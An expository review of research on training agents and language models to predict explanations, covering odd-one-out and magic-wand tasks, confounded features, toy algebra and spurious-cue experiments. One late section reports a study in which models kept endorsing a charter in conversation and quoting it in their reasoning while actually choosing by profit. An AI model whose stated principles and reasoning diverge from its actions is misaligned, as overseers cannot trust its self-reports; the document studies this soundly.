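It is also unclear whether the targets have to be sentences. To an agent with no prior language, "horizontal-striped" is an arbitrary label, so predicting a numbered code for each feature might have the same effect. Lampinen and colleagues think predictions in other forms could probably serve the same purpose, but they did not test codes that carry the same information as the sentences.

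## Choosing what the explanations say and who writes them

Anyone training an agent on explanations has to decide what they should mention, when they should appear, and who or what will write them. Lampinen and colleagues tried several alternatives in follow-up experiments, mostly in the two-dimensional room because training there takes the least compute.

| Change | Runs of each altered agent | Result |
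|---|---|---|
| Only property explanations, or only reward explanations | 2 | Depends on the task |
| Sentences true of the room that ignore the agent's behaviour | 3 | Much slower learning in the basic task, none in the magic-wand task |
| Random sentences | 3 | No benefit |
| Explanations as input instead of target | 3 | No benefit |
| Explanations as both input and target | 3 | Worse than target alone |
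| No image reconstruction | 2 | Little difference |
| Practice at finding a named property, instead of explanations | 2 | Almost no benefit |
| Only position and colour ever matter | 2 | Explanations add nothing |
| Only shape and texture ever matter | 2 | Explanations speed up learning |

The main experiments had three to five runs of each agent. Two or three runs are enough to distinguish an agent that learns a task from one that doesn't, but not to rank two agents that both learn it.

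### Property and reward explanations

In the basic two-dimensional task, agents learned from either type of explanation alone, though they learned much faster with both. In three dimensions, property explanations alone worked about as well as both types together. Reward explanations alone worked less well, but still better than no explanations. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this difference to memory demands, since predicting an object's properties while it is in view trains the agent to store them in a form it can use later. A reward explanation comes after the choice, when the agent no longer needs to compare the objects.

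Reward explanations mattered more in the magic-wand task, where the agent has three trials to experiment before a final trial worth ten times as much. On the hard levels, agents learned nothing from property explanations alone and something from reward explanations alone, but needed both to master the task in the available training time. A property explanation describes an object the same way whichever dimension earns reward. The reward explanations in this task named the relevant dimension, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". The explanation loss also had a weight of 0.2, about six times its weight in the other tasks, which gave these explanations more influence on training.

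The agent never read these sentences, so they did not simply give it the answer. To predict the word "shape", it had to combine what it had changed with the wand and whether its choice had earned a reward. It needed to work out the same thing for the final trial.

### Sentences that respond to the agent

Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents on sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to what the agent was doing. On about 10 per cent of steps, the program listed every property and reward explanation possible in that room and picked one at random. In the basic task, these agents eventually performed nearly as well as the main agents but took much longer to learn. In the magic-wand task they learned nothing, even on the easy levels.

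The experiment changed more than whether the explanations responded to behaviour, so it doesn't show that they work for that reason. A room with four objects has eight possible sentences, a property explanation and a reward explanation for each object. If the sentence is chosen at random, even an agent that knew everything about the room would have to guess which one was coming, so its average loss couldn't fall below ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. When the sentence describes the object next to the agent, the agent can usually predict it exactly, and can also learn which object the words refer to. In the magic-wand task, a randomly timed sentence may also require the agent to name the relevant dimension before it has done any experiments. To isolate the effect of responding to behaviour, researchers could keep the random choice of object but mark that object in the image.

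The random sentences tested whether predicting any structured text might help by keeping the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The program filled in the usual templates with randomly chosen features, regardless of what was in the room. Agents trained on these sentences did no better than agents without explanations.

Lampinen and colleagues think explanations given as input failed because an agent can ignore an input more easily than a prediction target. They did not test having the agent predict the explanation and then receive it as input on the next step, much as a language model does with each word.

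### Whether it has to be language

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, had already found that targets other than sentences could help, using puzzles modelled on an IQ test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with one missing, and the network chooses the missing picture from eight candidates. One to four rules govern the grid, and each rule combines a relation, a type of object and an attribute, such as a progression in the size of the shapes.

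Some networks also had to predict a "meta-target", a string of 12 bits recording which relations, objects and attributes the rules involved. The total loss was the answer loss plus 10 times the meta-target loss. Guessing the answer at random would give 12.5 per cent accuracy.

| Test puzzles | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and meta-targets |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 62.6% | 76.9% |
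| New pairs of familiar rules | 41.9% | 56.3% |
| New pairs of familiar attributes | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| Rules absent from training | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Colours or sizes beyond the training range | 17.2% | 15.5% |

The labels helped the network recombine what it had learned, but hardly helped with unfamiliar rules or values. They also contained less information than a sentence could. For example, a grid where shape sizes follow a progression and line colours follow a logical rule has the same bit string as a grid where the two relations are swapped. So a useful target need not be a sentence, or even a complete description of the rules. However, these networks were solving puzzles with known answers rather than learning to act from reward.

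Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, came closer to separating the form of a description from the information it carries. Their agent uncovers tiles on a four-by-four board and tries to find all the red ones while uncovering few white ones. People made some of the boards by filling in tiles to fit what they thought was "a very simple rule". A neural network generated the others to match the human boards statistically. People did better on the human boards, while an agent that learned from reward alone did better on the machine-made ones, even though it had trained on human boards.

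The researchers then trained agents to predict a vector representing one of four kinds of description:

- descriptions written by people
- a template listing the row and column of every red tile
- programs for drawing the board, using only basic commands
- programs that could also use routines learned from other boards

The human descriptions, coordinate lists, basic programs and programs with learned routines were all meant to specify the whole board, so they contained roughly the same information. The human descriptions and the programs with learned routines were shorter on average, because they used concepts that covered several tiles at once. Agents trained with these two also behaved more like people than agents trained with the other two. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the abstraction in the descriptions is what matters, which fits the fact that programs with learned routines worked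 as well as English.

The experiment doesn't settle the question, because a pretrained language model turned the written descriptions into vectors, and the model may represent ordinary English better than lists of coordinates. Agents that behaved more like people also did worse on the machine-made boards. Human abstractions are therefore a good choice when the agent's future tasks will follow patterns people find natural, but may be a poor choice otherwise.

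Unlike a pretrained model, the odd-one-out agents treat the English words as arbitrary labels. The labels still have a structure, because all red objects share the word "red" and all correct choices share the word "uniquely".

A control could remove this structure but keep the information by replacing each property explanation with a single number. There are 19 × 11 × 6 × 4 = 5,016 combinations of colour, shape, texture and position, so the numbers would run from 1 to 5,016, and those for two red objects would have nothing in common. Another agent would predict four separate labels, one for each property, at the same moments. If the labels worked as well as sentences, the sentence form would be unnecessary. If the single number did worse, the benefit would depend on using the same word for similar objects. The researchers would have to adjust the loss weights, because a seven-word property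 explanation starts with a loss of 48 nats and the single number would start at about 8.5.

### Where explanations did not help

In *Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations*, Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play a two-player arithmetic game against a more capable program. For each of its own moves, the program could explain how much more or less reward up to three other moves would have earned. The agent received these explanations as numbers, though they would be easy to put into sentences. The researchers compared agents that learned from experience alone with agents that also received explanations, demonstrations, or both. They ran each version 100 times and gave every agent 100,000 examples in total.

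Tulli and colleagues expected agents given both explanations and demonstrations to learn fastest, but the combination brought no improvement. Agents given only explanations needed the fewest examples to win most of their games, but the researchers concluded that the data did not confirm their hypothesis. They suspect that other learning settings mattered more. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed because they did not refer to the abstract structure of the task.

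The agent's design may be a more important reason. It stored a separate value for each move in each position, so it had no shared representation that an explanation could change. The explanations only gave it more examples. The game was also easy, since agents began to beat the program after fewer than 250 examples. So this experiment is weak evidence against training a neural network to predict explanations.

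Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, give stronger reasons for doubt. They reviewed four studies that used written explanations as extra targets for language tasks, including Camburu and colleagues', and none had found an improvement in task performance. In their own experiments, their model instead retrieved explanations of earlier training examples and took them as input alongside the new example.

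They first tested this on an artificial task with sequences of 20 numbers. The first two numbers determine which others the model has to count. If a sequence begins with 962 and 1, the model has to decide whether it contains more 80s than 40s. If it begins with 962 and 2, the relevant numbers are 17 and 27. The explanation is the list "962, 80, 40, 17, 27". With 5,000 training sequences, a model without explanations got about 62 per cent right, and one that retrieved explanations got over 98 per cent. Even with 50,000, a model without explanations reached only 87 per cent.

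Retrieval produced no statistically significant improvement on three datasets of real text. On the full e-SNLI dataset, for example, accuracy was 91.4 per cent with retrieval and 91.1 without. Hase and Bansal propose several conditions for success. An explanation has to supply something the model can't easily infer from the example. A pretrained model may gain little from an explanation like "Not all babies are blonde" because it already has that knowledge. The explanation also has to be relevant to other examples, and the model needs a way to find it. When Hase and Bansal removed the identifying number (962 above) from the sequences, accuracy fell from 98.6 to 54.7 per cent.

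This may be why targets helped the odd-one-out agents but not the language models. The agents started with no knowledge of language or objects and got one reward per episode, so each sentence added a lot of information. The language models had extensive pretraining and a correct label for every example.

Hase and Bansal also tested whether explanations could direct a model to the causal feature. They made the two pairs of numbers agree in every training sequence, although only one pair determined the label. When the explanation listed only the causal pair, the model still scored about 75 per cent on sequences where the pairs could disagree, the score it would get by answering yes whenever either pair met the condition. It did no better with these explanations when the pairs were uncorrelated in training. Hase and Bansal point out that the model had no reason to interpret two extra numbers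 as an instruction to count them.

The odd-one-out agents did follow explanations that mentioned a single confounded feature. They were trained to predict the explanations, and although the odd object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, the values of these features appeared in different combinations across episodes. The agents could therefore learn what "striped" referred to separately from "red".

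Later work on text has been more encouraging. Hase and Bansal (2022), in a workshop version of their paper, list three cases in which written explanations improved language models when used as inputs. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2022) reports a 3 per cent gain in accuracy on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, from a method that takes the properties of human explanations into account. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) also concludes that human explanations can help models learn from less data and perform better on unfamiliar kinds of text. The evidence against explanations therefore applies mainly to adding them as a plain extra target for a pretrained language model.

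### Who writes the explanations

Templates like those in the odd-one-out experiments take almost no work per sentence, and the program that fills them in has access to the rule that determines the reward. But someone has to know that rule and write the templates, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. Even when the program has access to the rule, its sentences may not identify the right cause, as the texture-only templates in the confounded rooms showed.

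People can explain tasks that nobody has reduced to a rule, but they cost much more. Kumar and colleagues collected 9 to 12 descriptions of each of 500 boards, with each participant describing 25, so they needed roughly 200 people even though the boards were very small pictures. An agent's behaviour also changes throughout training, and people can't comment on every step, so Lampinen and colleagues suggest having them annotate recordings of past episodes. The instructions to annotators matter too, because people describe the same thing differently. Some of Kumar and colleagues' participants named a pattern, while others described the board almost tile by tile.

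People can only explain causes they understand. Lampinen and colleagues cite protein structure prediction as an area where machine learning is promising partly because human understanding is poor. They also warn that some domains may have no simple explanation, so forcing a system to follow one could do harm. Predicting explanations as an extra task carries less of this risk, since the policy can ignore them. Human explanations of text tasks also often reveal the correct label. This is harmless when the explanation is a prediction target, but if the model receives it as input at test time, the model may appear to have improved when a person has given it the answer.

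Pretrained models could describe far more situations than people could. Lampinen and colleagues expected them to be useful for property explanations, but thought in 2022 that they might lack causal or task-specific knowledge and might work poorly on images unlike their training data, such as Atari games. Models have improved greatly since then, but in a confounded room, where one object has a unique colour, shape and texture, no model could determine from the picture alone which of these determines the reward. It would need to be given the rule or the results of interventions. It therefore makes sense to use a pretrained model for property explanations, which mostly require recognising what is in view, and to get reward explanations from a source with information about how the task works.

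Kumar and colleagues' drawing programs are another possible source of explanations. The software that wrote them found useful routines by looking for parts that many programs shared. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs. Writing the programs this way requires no human descriptions, but someone still has to design the basic commands. The routines also summarise patterns in the boards, and these patterns need not be causes of anything.

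### Signs of a poor choice

An explanation loss that falls while task performance stays the same is a warning sign. Hase and Bansal call it "concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without affecting its task performance. This pattern is normal early in training, though, because even successful agents learn the sentences before the task.

A head that has learned the wording but guesses the content has a loss of about 8.5 nats for a property explanation in the two-dimensional room. A head trained on random property explanations would stop improving at about this loss. If an agent's explanation loss levels off near this value, the agent probably can't predict the content of the sentences from what it has observed.

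If the loss falls much further and performance still doesn't improve, the agent has learned to describe its surroundings, but the explanations may not be useful for the task. They may leave out what the task depends on, as property explanations do in the magic-wand task, or repeat what the agent already knew. A loss that drops to almost zero immediately suggests that the agent is copying the explanation from its input.

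It is also useful to check whether the agent does better on cases it explains correctly. Barrett and colleagues' network solved 87 per cent of puzzles when it correctly predicted the meta-target, which encodes the puzzle's rules, and 35 per cent when it didn't. Some puzzles may be easier both to solve and to explain, so this doesn't prove that predicting the rules helped. But without this correlation, the explanations would probably have little to do with the task.

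Better performance on familiar cases can also fail to carry over to unfamiliar ones. In Barrett and colleagues' experiment with a restricted range of colours and sizes, adding meta-targets raised accuracy on new puzzles within that range from 69 to 94 per cent, but accuracy on puzzles outside it fell from 17 to 16 per cent.

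## Testing which feature the agent has learned to use

A researcher can find out which of several confounded features an agent uses with the following test:

1. Build training episodes in which several features all identify the right choice.
2. Train some agents on reward alone. Train others on the same rewards plus explanations that mention a single feature, with a separate group of agents for each feature.
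3. Train a further group on shuffled explanations, which look the same but have nothing to do with the current episode.
4. Put every agent in new episodes where each feature points to a different choice, and count the choices.

The agents trained on reward alone show which feature the network tends to use without training on explanations. The groups that explain different features all get the same kind of extra training, so a difference between them must come from what the explanations mention. The shuffled explanations show whether predicting text of any kind would change the agent's choices.

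### Three features with the same reward

Lampinen and colleagues ran most of this test in their two-dimensional room, with colour, shape and texture as the confounded features. All four objects have the same kind of position, so position does not distinguish them. The table shows how often the agents chose each object in the deconfounded test, averaged over three runs of each kind of agent, with standard deviations. An agent choosing at random would pick each object 25 per cent of the time.

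| Odd feature | Agents without explanations chose it | Agents trained to explain it chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% ± 2.6 | 95.5% ± 0.9 |
| Shape | 24.2% ± 7.6 | 87.5% ± 2.9 |
| Texture | 15.4% ± 6.7 | 86.2% ± 0.9 |

Without explanations, the agents favoured colour. Explanations about colour strengthened this preference, and explanations about shape or texture reversed it. The rewards were the same for every group, so the difference came from which feature the explanations mentioned. Explanations will steer agents towards the causal feature only if the person or program writing them knows the cause and names it.

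Training agents to explain texture could harm their performance if only colour mattered. Based on the same figures, the agents that explained texture can have chosen the odd colour at most 13.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing and much worse than the agents without explanations. The designer would not see the mistake in training, where texture and colour earn the same reward.

Lampinen and colleagues did not report results with shuffled explanations for this version of the task, though random sentences had no benefit in the ordinary odd-one-out rooms. The missing comparison matters less because the three groups with explanations behaved differently from one another, which a general effect of predicting text can't explain.

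A more important limitation is that the test only shows which feature the agent follows when features conflict. An agent that picks the odd texture may still use colour when all the textures match. The agents without explanations seem to have used several features at once. If each had settled on one, the share of colour choices in any run would have been close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the three runs would probably have differed far more than they did. To measure how well an agent can use each feature, a researcher could add rooms where the objects differ in only one feature. An agent that chooses well by texture and equally well by colour in these rooms has learned to use both, even if it follows only one when they conflict.

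Lampinen, Chan and colleagues later ran this kind of test on agents that learn by imitation. A little algebra shows why neither version of the test guarantees that explanations will have the same effect in another network.

### A toy model

Confounded training data leave the agent's weights undetermined. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues) shows this for a robot arm that learns to pick up a coffee cup by copying a person. A bowl always stands next to the cup during the demonstrations, so the robot could learn to reach for the cup or for the place beside the bowl.

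Let each row of a matrix X hold what the robot observes at one moment, and let W* be the weights that turn those observations into the person's actions. If the bowl's position follows exactly from the cup's, there are non-zero matrices V for which XV = 0. The robot can then learn W* + V instead of W* and still copy every demonstration perfectly, because

X(W* + V) = XW*

When someone moves the bowl, the new observations no longer cancel V, and the robot reaches for the wrong place. More demonstrations with the bowl beside the cup would not help.

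An invented example with two features shows how an explanation can settle the matter. It is an illustration and not a result from any experiment. Let x₁ stand for an object's texture and x₂ for its colour, each either +1 or −1. The agent has a single shared unit,

h = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂

The policy outputs a·h and the explanation head outputs b·h. In the policy's training data x₁ always equals x₂, and the right output is their common value. The policy's average squared error is

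(a(u₁ + u₂) − 1)²

With a = 1, this is zero whenever u₁ + u₂ = 1. One solution is u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, which uses only texture. Another is u₁ = ¼ and u₂ = ¾. Given a test object with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the second solution outputs ¼ − ¾ = −½, so the policy follows colour.

The explanation head has to output x₁, and in its training data x₁ and x₂ vary independently. Its average squared error is

(bu₁ − 1)² + (bu₂)²

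This is zero only if bu₁ = 1 and bu₂ = 0. Since b can't be zero, u₂ must be zero. The shared unit then contains only texture, and the policy has to follow texture because the unit is its only input. If the head had to output x₂ instead, the same argument would force u₁ to zero and the policy would follow colour.

The result depends on x₁ and x₂ sometimes differing in the explanation data. If they were always equal there too, the head's error would be (b(u₁ + u₂) − 1)², which, like the policy's error, doesn't determine how the sum is split between u₁ and u₂. The odd-one-out rooms avoid this problem because textures and colours appear in different combinations from one episode to the next.

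It also depends on having only one shared unit. If the agent has two, with h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, the head can explain texture perfectly by reading h₁. The policy outputs a₁h₁ + a₂h₂, which earns full reward whenever a₁ + a₂ = 1. An agent with a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1 therefore earns full reward by choosing by colour, even though its explanations describe texture perfectly.

Which solution such an agent reaches depends on how it learns. Suppose that the shared units are fixed at h₁ = k₁x₁ and h₂ = k₂x₂, where k₁ and k₂ are the strengths of the two signals, and that the policy's weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its signal, so texture ends up contributing

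k₁² / (k₁² + k₂²)

of the policy's output. If training on explanations has made the texture signal twice as strong as the colour signal, texture contributes ⅘ and colour ⅕. When they conflict, the output is ⅘ − ⅕ = ⅗ in texture's favour. If the colour signal is still the stronger one, the policy follows colour.

The odd-one-out agents' shared representation is easily large enough to encode features that the explanations don't mention. The explanations could not have removed those features, so they probably steered the agents by making one feature easier to use. The 86 per cent for texture is therefore an experimental result that does not follow from the algebra, and a different network or a different weight on the explanation loss might lower it.

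Dai and colleagues take a stricter approach and hide everything except the relevant objects while the policy learns. The person demonstrating the task names these objects aloud or sticks small markers on them, and software blacks out the rest of the images. Afterwards, another network learns to extract the same features from the full images. This prevents the policy from coming to depend on a bowl that has been blacked out, but if the person forgets to mention something that matters, it is hidden too.

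### Planted cues in language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models by planting a cue in the training data. For each task, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, selected 1,000 training examples, 500 for each answer, so that every example with one answer contained the cue and no example with the other did. The cues were long inputs, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership of one of two groups into which software had sorted the texts. The test examples kept their natural mix of cues and answers, so a model that relied on the cue would make mistakes.

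They trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, either to give the answer alone or to write an explanation and then the answer. People wrote the training explanations, such as "Snowsuits are too thick to be worn in hot weather" for a question about which of two sentences makes more sense. The table averages over the four cues. The correlation is between the model's answers and the presence of the cue, so a lower correlation means the model relied on the cue less.

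| Task | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, with explanations | Correlation, answers only | Correlation, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more sensible sentence (ComVE) | 91.9% | 91.7% | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Checking facts (CREAK) | 69.1% | 79.1% | 0.540 | 0.232 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 71.4% | 84.4% | 0.494 | 0.179 |
| Detecting offensive posts (SBIC) | 67.9% | 70.4% | 0.363 | 0.161 |

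Explanations helped most where the model would otherwise have relied heavily on the cue. They made almost no difference to accuracy on ComVE, where the model hardly used the cue without them. When the training data contained no planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points on three tasks and raised it by 0.8 points on CREAK. With planted cues, explanations raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points for the largest GPT-3 model and 1.8 points for the smallest.

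Unlike the odd-one-out agents, these models wrote the explanation before the answer, so the improvement could come from changes to their internal representations, from reading their own explanations at test time, or from both. The explanations also described real reasons for the answers and didn't mention the cue, so this experiment could not show whether explanations about the cue would have made the models rely on it more.

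Ludan and colleagues did include a version of the shuffled control. In two of the tasks, they replaced each explanation with one from another example that had the same answer. The swapped explanations raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points over no explanations, while the real ones raised it by 10.3. Most of the benefit therefore depended on each explanation describing its own example. Ludan and colleagues suggest that the swapped explanations may have distracted the model from the cue. They may also have carried some information, because explanations for the same answer tend to resemble each other.

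The average correlations for this control are misleading because positive and negative values cancel out. On CREAK, the average is 0.12 with swapped explanations and 0.25 with real ones, which makes the swapped ones look better. With swapped explanations, however, one cue has a correlation of −0.43, which offsets much of the positive correlation with the others. Ignoring the signs, the swapped average rises to 0.40, while the real one stays at 0.25. A model that always does the opposite of what a cue suggests still depends on the cue, so researchers should look at each cue separately.

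### Why another test found the opposite

At about the same time, *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) reached a less favourable conclusion. Ross and colleagues looked for cues that the datasets already contained instead of planting them. For example, in data about whether a second sentence follows from a first, the word "sleeping" is more common in second sentences that contradict the first, and pairs that share most of their words tend to be labelled "follows". They picked out the test examples in which these cues point to the wrong answer. They also used two outside datasets that experts designed to expose such shortcuts.

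Their six models, from the BART, GPT-2 and T5 families, had between 140 and 774 million parameters, making them much smaller than GPT-3. Each learned to give its answer before its explanation, so this design is closer to that of the odd-one-out agents than Ludan and colleagues' is.

On the sentence task, explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models less dependent on cues when there was little training data. With more data, up to 100,000 examples, explanations made most of these models more dependent on cues by several measures. The T5 models gave mixed results, but explanations hurt both of them on one of the outside datasets at every amount of data. On a second task, answering common-sense questions, explanations generally helped the large BART and GPT-2 models and tended to hurt the others when Ross and colleagues used all 7,598 training examples.

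Differences between the experiments help reconcile the two sets of results. Ludan and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples. This was the smallest amount that Ross and colleagues tried, and they also found benefits in that range. The planted cues were perfectly correlated with the answer, while natural cues are weaker and usually numerous. When Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one planted cue, explanations improved accuracy only when the cue's correlation with the answer exceeded 0.8.

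*Spurious Tool Use* also reports a threshold. Language-model agents learned to make unnecessary web searches when an irrelevant cue matched the type of task in at least 80 per cent of training examples, but mostly did not at 70 per cent or below. If the types of task are equally common, an 80 per cent match is a correlation of 0.6, so the two thresholds differ. Both results give a practical reason for including agents without explanations. If these agents don't pick up the planted cue, the test can't show whether explanations would have corrected reliance on it.

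That experiment also brought unnecessary searches close to zero without any explanations, by adding a reward for using a tool only when the task required it. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. Designing this reward requires knowing when a tool is necessary, much as writing a good explanation requires knowing the cause. Where a developer can express that knowledge as a reward, it acts on the policy directly and more reliably than an explanation would.

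### Reasons for a preference

An explanation can also shape the reward. Many robots learn from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of recordings to score behaviour. Each choice carries at most one bit of information. If a person always prefers recordings of the robot picking up a large red cube to recordings of it picking up a small blue one, the model can't learn from those choices whether size or colour matters.

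In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". They tested their method, ReCouPLe, on a simulated robot arm, using a program to supply the preferences and reasons. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the placing and pushing tasks. In the test, these colours were swapped.

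The reward model turns a recording τ into a vector φ(τ). A pretrained language model, which stays fixed, turns the task instruction into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The reward is the product φ(τ)·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

This also splits the reward into two parts, r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. If the person prefers recording A to recording B, the stricter version of the method minimises

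−log σ(r∥(A) − r∥(B)) + λ(r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first term makes the part linked to the reason account for the preference. The other term penalises any difference between the recordings in the remaining part, so that it can't favour either one. A further term, left out here, keeps the reason's part from taking over the whole reward.

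Hwang and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that only adds a loss for the reason. It trains φ·ψ to be higher for the preferred recording, but the reward can still use any other information. This method resembles an ordinary explanation head, which adds a prediction without restricting the policy. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct recording higher after the colour swap, averaged over the tasks. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

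| Input and number of tasks | No reasons | Added loss only | ReCouPLe, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object properties, two tasks | 71.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Object properties, four tasks | 86.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Camera images, two tasks | 42.0% | 55.2% | 84.7% |
| Camera images, four tasks | 70.5% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

The added loss made no difference in the first two rows, but with camera images and four tasks it removed more than half of the errors. Hwang and colleagues describe its benefit as slight, which is fair only for the first two rows. The extra prediction may have helped more with images because the model had to learn to see size in them, whereas the first two versions gave it size as a number.

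ReCouPLe's restriction on the remaining reward accounts for most of its advantage in the versions with object properties. Without this restriction, average accuracy after the swap fell from about 87 to 73 per cent with two tasks, and from 88 to 75 with four. This fits the toy model, in which the policy could ignore the explanation as long as it could read another unit.

Even the stricter method doesn't determine what the reason refers to. In the picking task alone, the network could represent colour in the direction of "the cube is larger" and satisfy every term, since the larger cube is always red. The other tasks make this harder because they pair the same reason with a blue cube. But the network could still learn to look for red when picking and blue when placing. In the first version of the experiment, the model was right on only 82 per cent of the picking pairs after the swap. As in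 the toy model, the feature named in the reason has to vary separately from the others somewhere in the data.

When only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason, the reward model's accuracy on picking was still 78 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without reasons. Replacing the single reason with 16 different wordings raised picking accuracy from 82 to 87 per cent, even though some of them, such as "red cube is larger", also mentioned the misleading colour. Hwang and colleagues didn't test reasons that named only the wrong feature. A follow-up could give "the cube is red" as the reason in picking and "the cube is blue" in placing, and check whether the reward model follows colour more closely than it does without reasons.

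### When the examples contradict the words

In all these tests, the training examples either fitted the explanations or were neutral between them and the alternative. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a few examples support the alternative instead. The models are first trained on many invented documents about what motivates a certain kind of decision-maker, and then on examples of decisions. They don't learn to explain their own choices, but the logic of the test is otherwise the same as in the odd-one-out rooms.

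Each model acted as a dispatcher who chose one of five ships for a trading run. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and others read about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules. All then trained on 8,192 decisions in which the most profitable ship was also the one the charter required. In the test, the charter required a different ship from the most profitable one.

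The documents determined which principle the models followed. Versions of GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and those that had read about profit chose the most profitable ship 92 per cent of the time. So a description can resolve an ambiguity for a language model much as it did for the odd-one-out agents, and again either description worked.

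Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the opposite principle. The first group now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second group chose profit 46 per cent of the time.

The toy model suggests why so few examples can matter. Suppose the explanations name texture, but texture and colour disagree in 2 per cent of the policy's examples, and in those colour gives the right answer. With a single shared unit that contains only texture, the policy's best output is 0.96x₁, which still follows texture and has an average squared error of about 0.08. With a second unit for colour, the policy can reduce its error to zero by switching to colour, without increasing the explanation head's error. Even a few contradictory examples therefore favour the switch, given enough training.

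If agents that learn to explain themselves behave the same way, a designer could correct a wrong explanation by adding a few episodes in which the features disagree, but a few mistaken rewards could also undo a correct explanation. These agents may behave differently, because the models in this study finished reading the documents before they saw any decisions. An agent with an explanation head trains on explanations and rewards together, so the explanations affect the shared representation throughout training.

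The training method also mattered. In another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the charter documents changed 34 per cent of choices when the model learned by copying example decisions, but only 8 per cent when it learned by reinforcement learning without writing out its reasoning. Versions that did write out their reasoning often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the most profitable ship anyway. In GLM-4.5-Air, models that had switched to choosing by profit after the contradictory examples still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as those that had not. The test with conflicting choices showed which principle they followed, but asking them would have given the wrong answer.

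## Whether explanation training teaches the causal structure of the world

Agents trained on explanations about texture chose objects by texture, even though texture had no more causal effect on the reward than colour did. To show that it has learned about causes, an agent would have to find out for itself which feature matters. The magic-wand task of Lampinen and colleagues requires this, because the feature that determines the reward changes between episodes and nothing in the room shows which it is.

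### Three experiments and a final choice

In all four trials of an episode, the agent earns a reward only by choosing an object that is unique along one hidden dimension (colour, shape or texture). The three experimental trials start with no unique object, so the agent has to make one unique with its single use of the wand. In the final trial, the wand does nothing, and the objects are arranged as in the deconfounded test.

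Suppose that texture is the hidden dimension. An easy episode might go like this:

1. The agent finds four red striped triangles. It turns one of them blue, chooses it and gets no reward, so the hidden dimension isn't colour.
2. It finds four green checkered squares. It turns one into a triangle, chooses it and again gets nothing. Only texture is left.
3. It changes the texture of one object, chooses that object and gets a reward of 1.
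4. It ignores the oddly coloured and oddly shaped objects, chooses the oddly textured one and gets 10.

On the hard levels, the features come in pairs, such as two red objects and two blue ones. If the agent turns a red object blue, the other red object becomes the odd one out. The agent therefore has to choose an object it hasn't changed.

Lampinen and colleagues trained four agents of each kind. The table gives the share of correct choices, with standard deviations across runs.

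| Objects at the start of an experiment | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All alike (easy) | 96.9% ± 0.3 | 24.0% ± 0.6 |
| In pairs (hard) | 90.5% ± 1.6 | 24.6% ± 1.2 |

The agents without explanations did no better than guessing. They did not learn to avoid the object with nothing odd about it, which would have raised their score to 33 per cent. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about causal learning than it looks. These agents may have failed because they never learned to recognise an odd object, which is hard to learn from reward when no object is odd until the agent has used the wand correctly.

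The agents trained with explanations learned to experiment. An agent that didn't find out which dimension mattered in the current episode could score at most 33 per cent on average.

### What the training sentences gave away

The teacher's sentence after each choice named the hidden dimension, even if the choice was wrong. In the episode above, the explanation head would therefore have to predict the word "texture" after the failed colour experiment, and the best it can do is to give each dimension the probability

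p(dimension | what the agent has seen and done so far)

An agent that chose an object without using the wand would have learned nothing about the hidden dimension, so each dimension would have a probability of ⅓ and the loss on the word would be ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. After the failed colour experiment, shape and texture have a probability of ½ each, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. After the failed shape experiment, only texture remains, and the loss can fall to zero. Training the head therefore also trains the agent's memory to work out the hidden dimension from the results of its experiments.

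A sceptic might say that explanation training is just a roundabout way of supervising a hidden task variable. Earlier research, which Lampinen and colleagues cite, had found that training a network to infer which task it faces can help it learn to adapt. If the sceptic is right, a plain label for the hidden dimension might work as well as a sentence, but Lampinen and colleagues did not report this comparison.

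The sceptical reading is correct about what the teacher supplied, but it does not fully account for what the agents learned, because the explanation loss does not reward informative experiments. The loss can make an experiment's result easier for the policy to use, but the agent still has to learn from reward that using the wand is worthwhile. At test time, it also has to find the relevant dimension without help.

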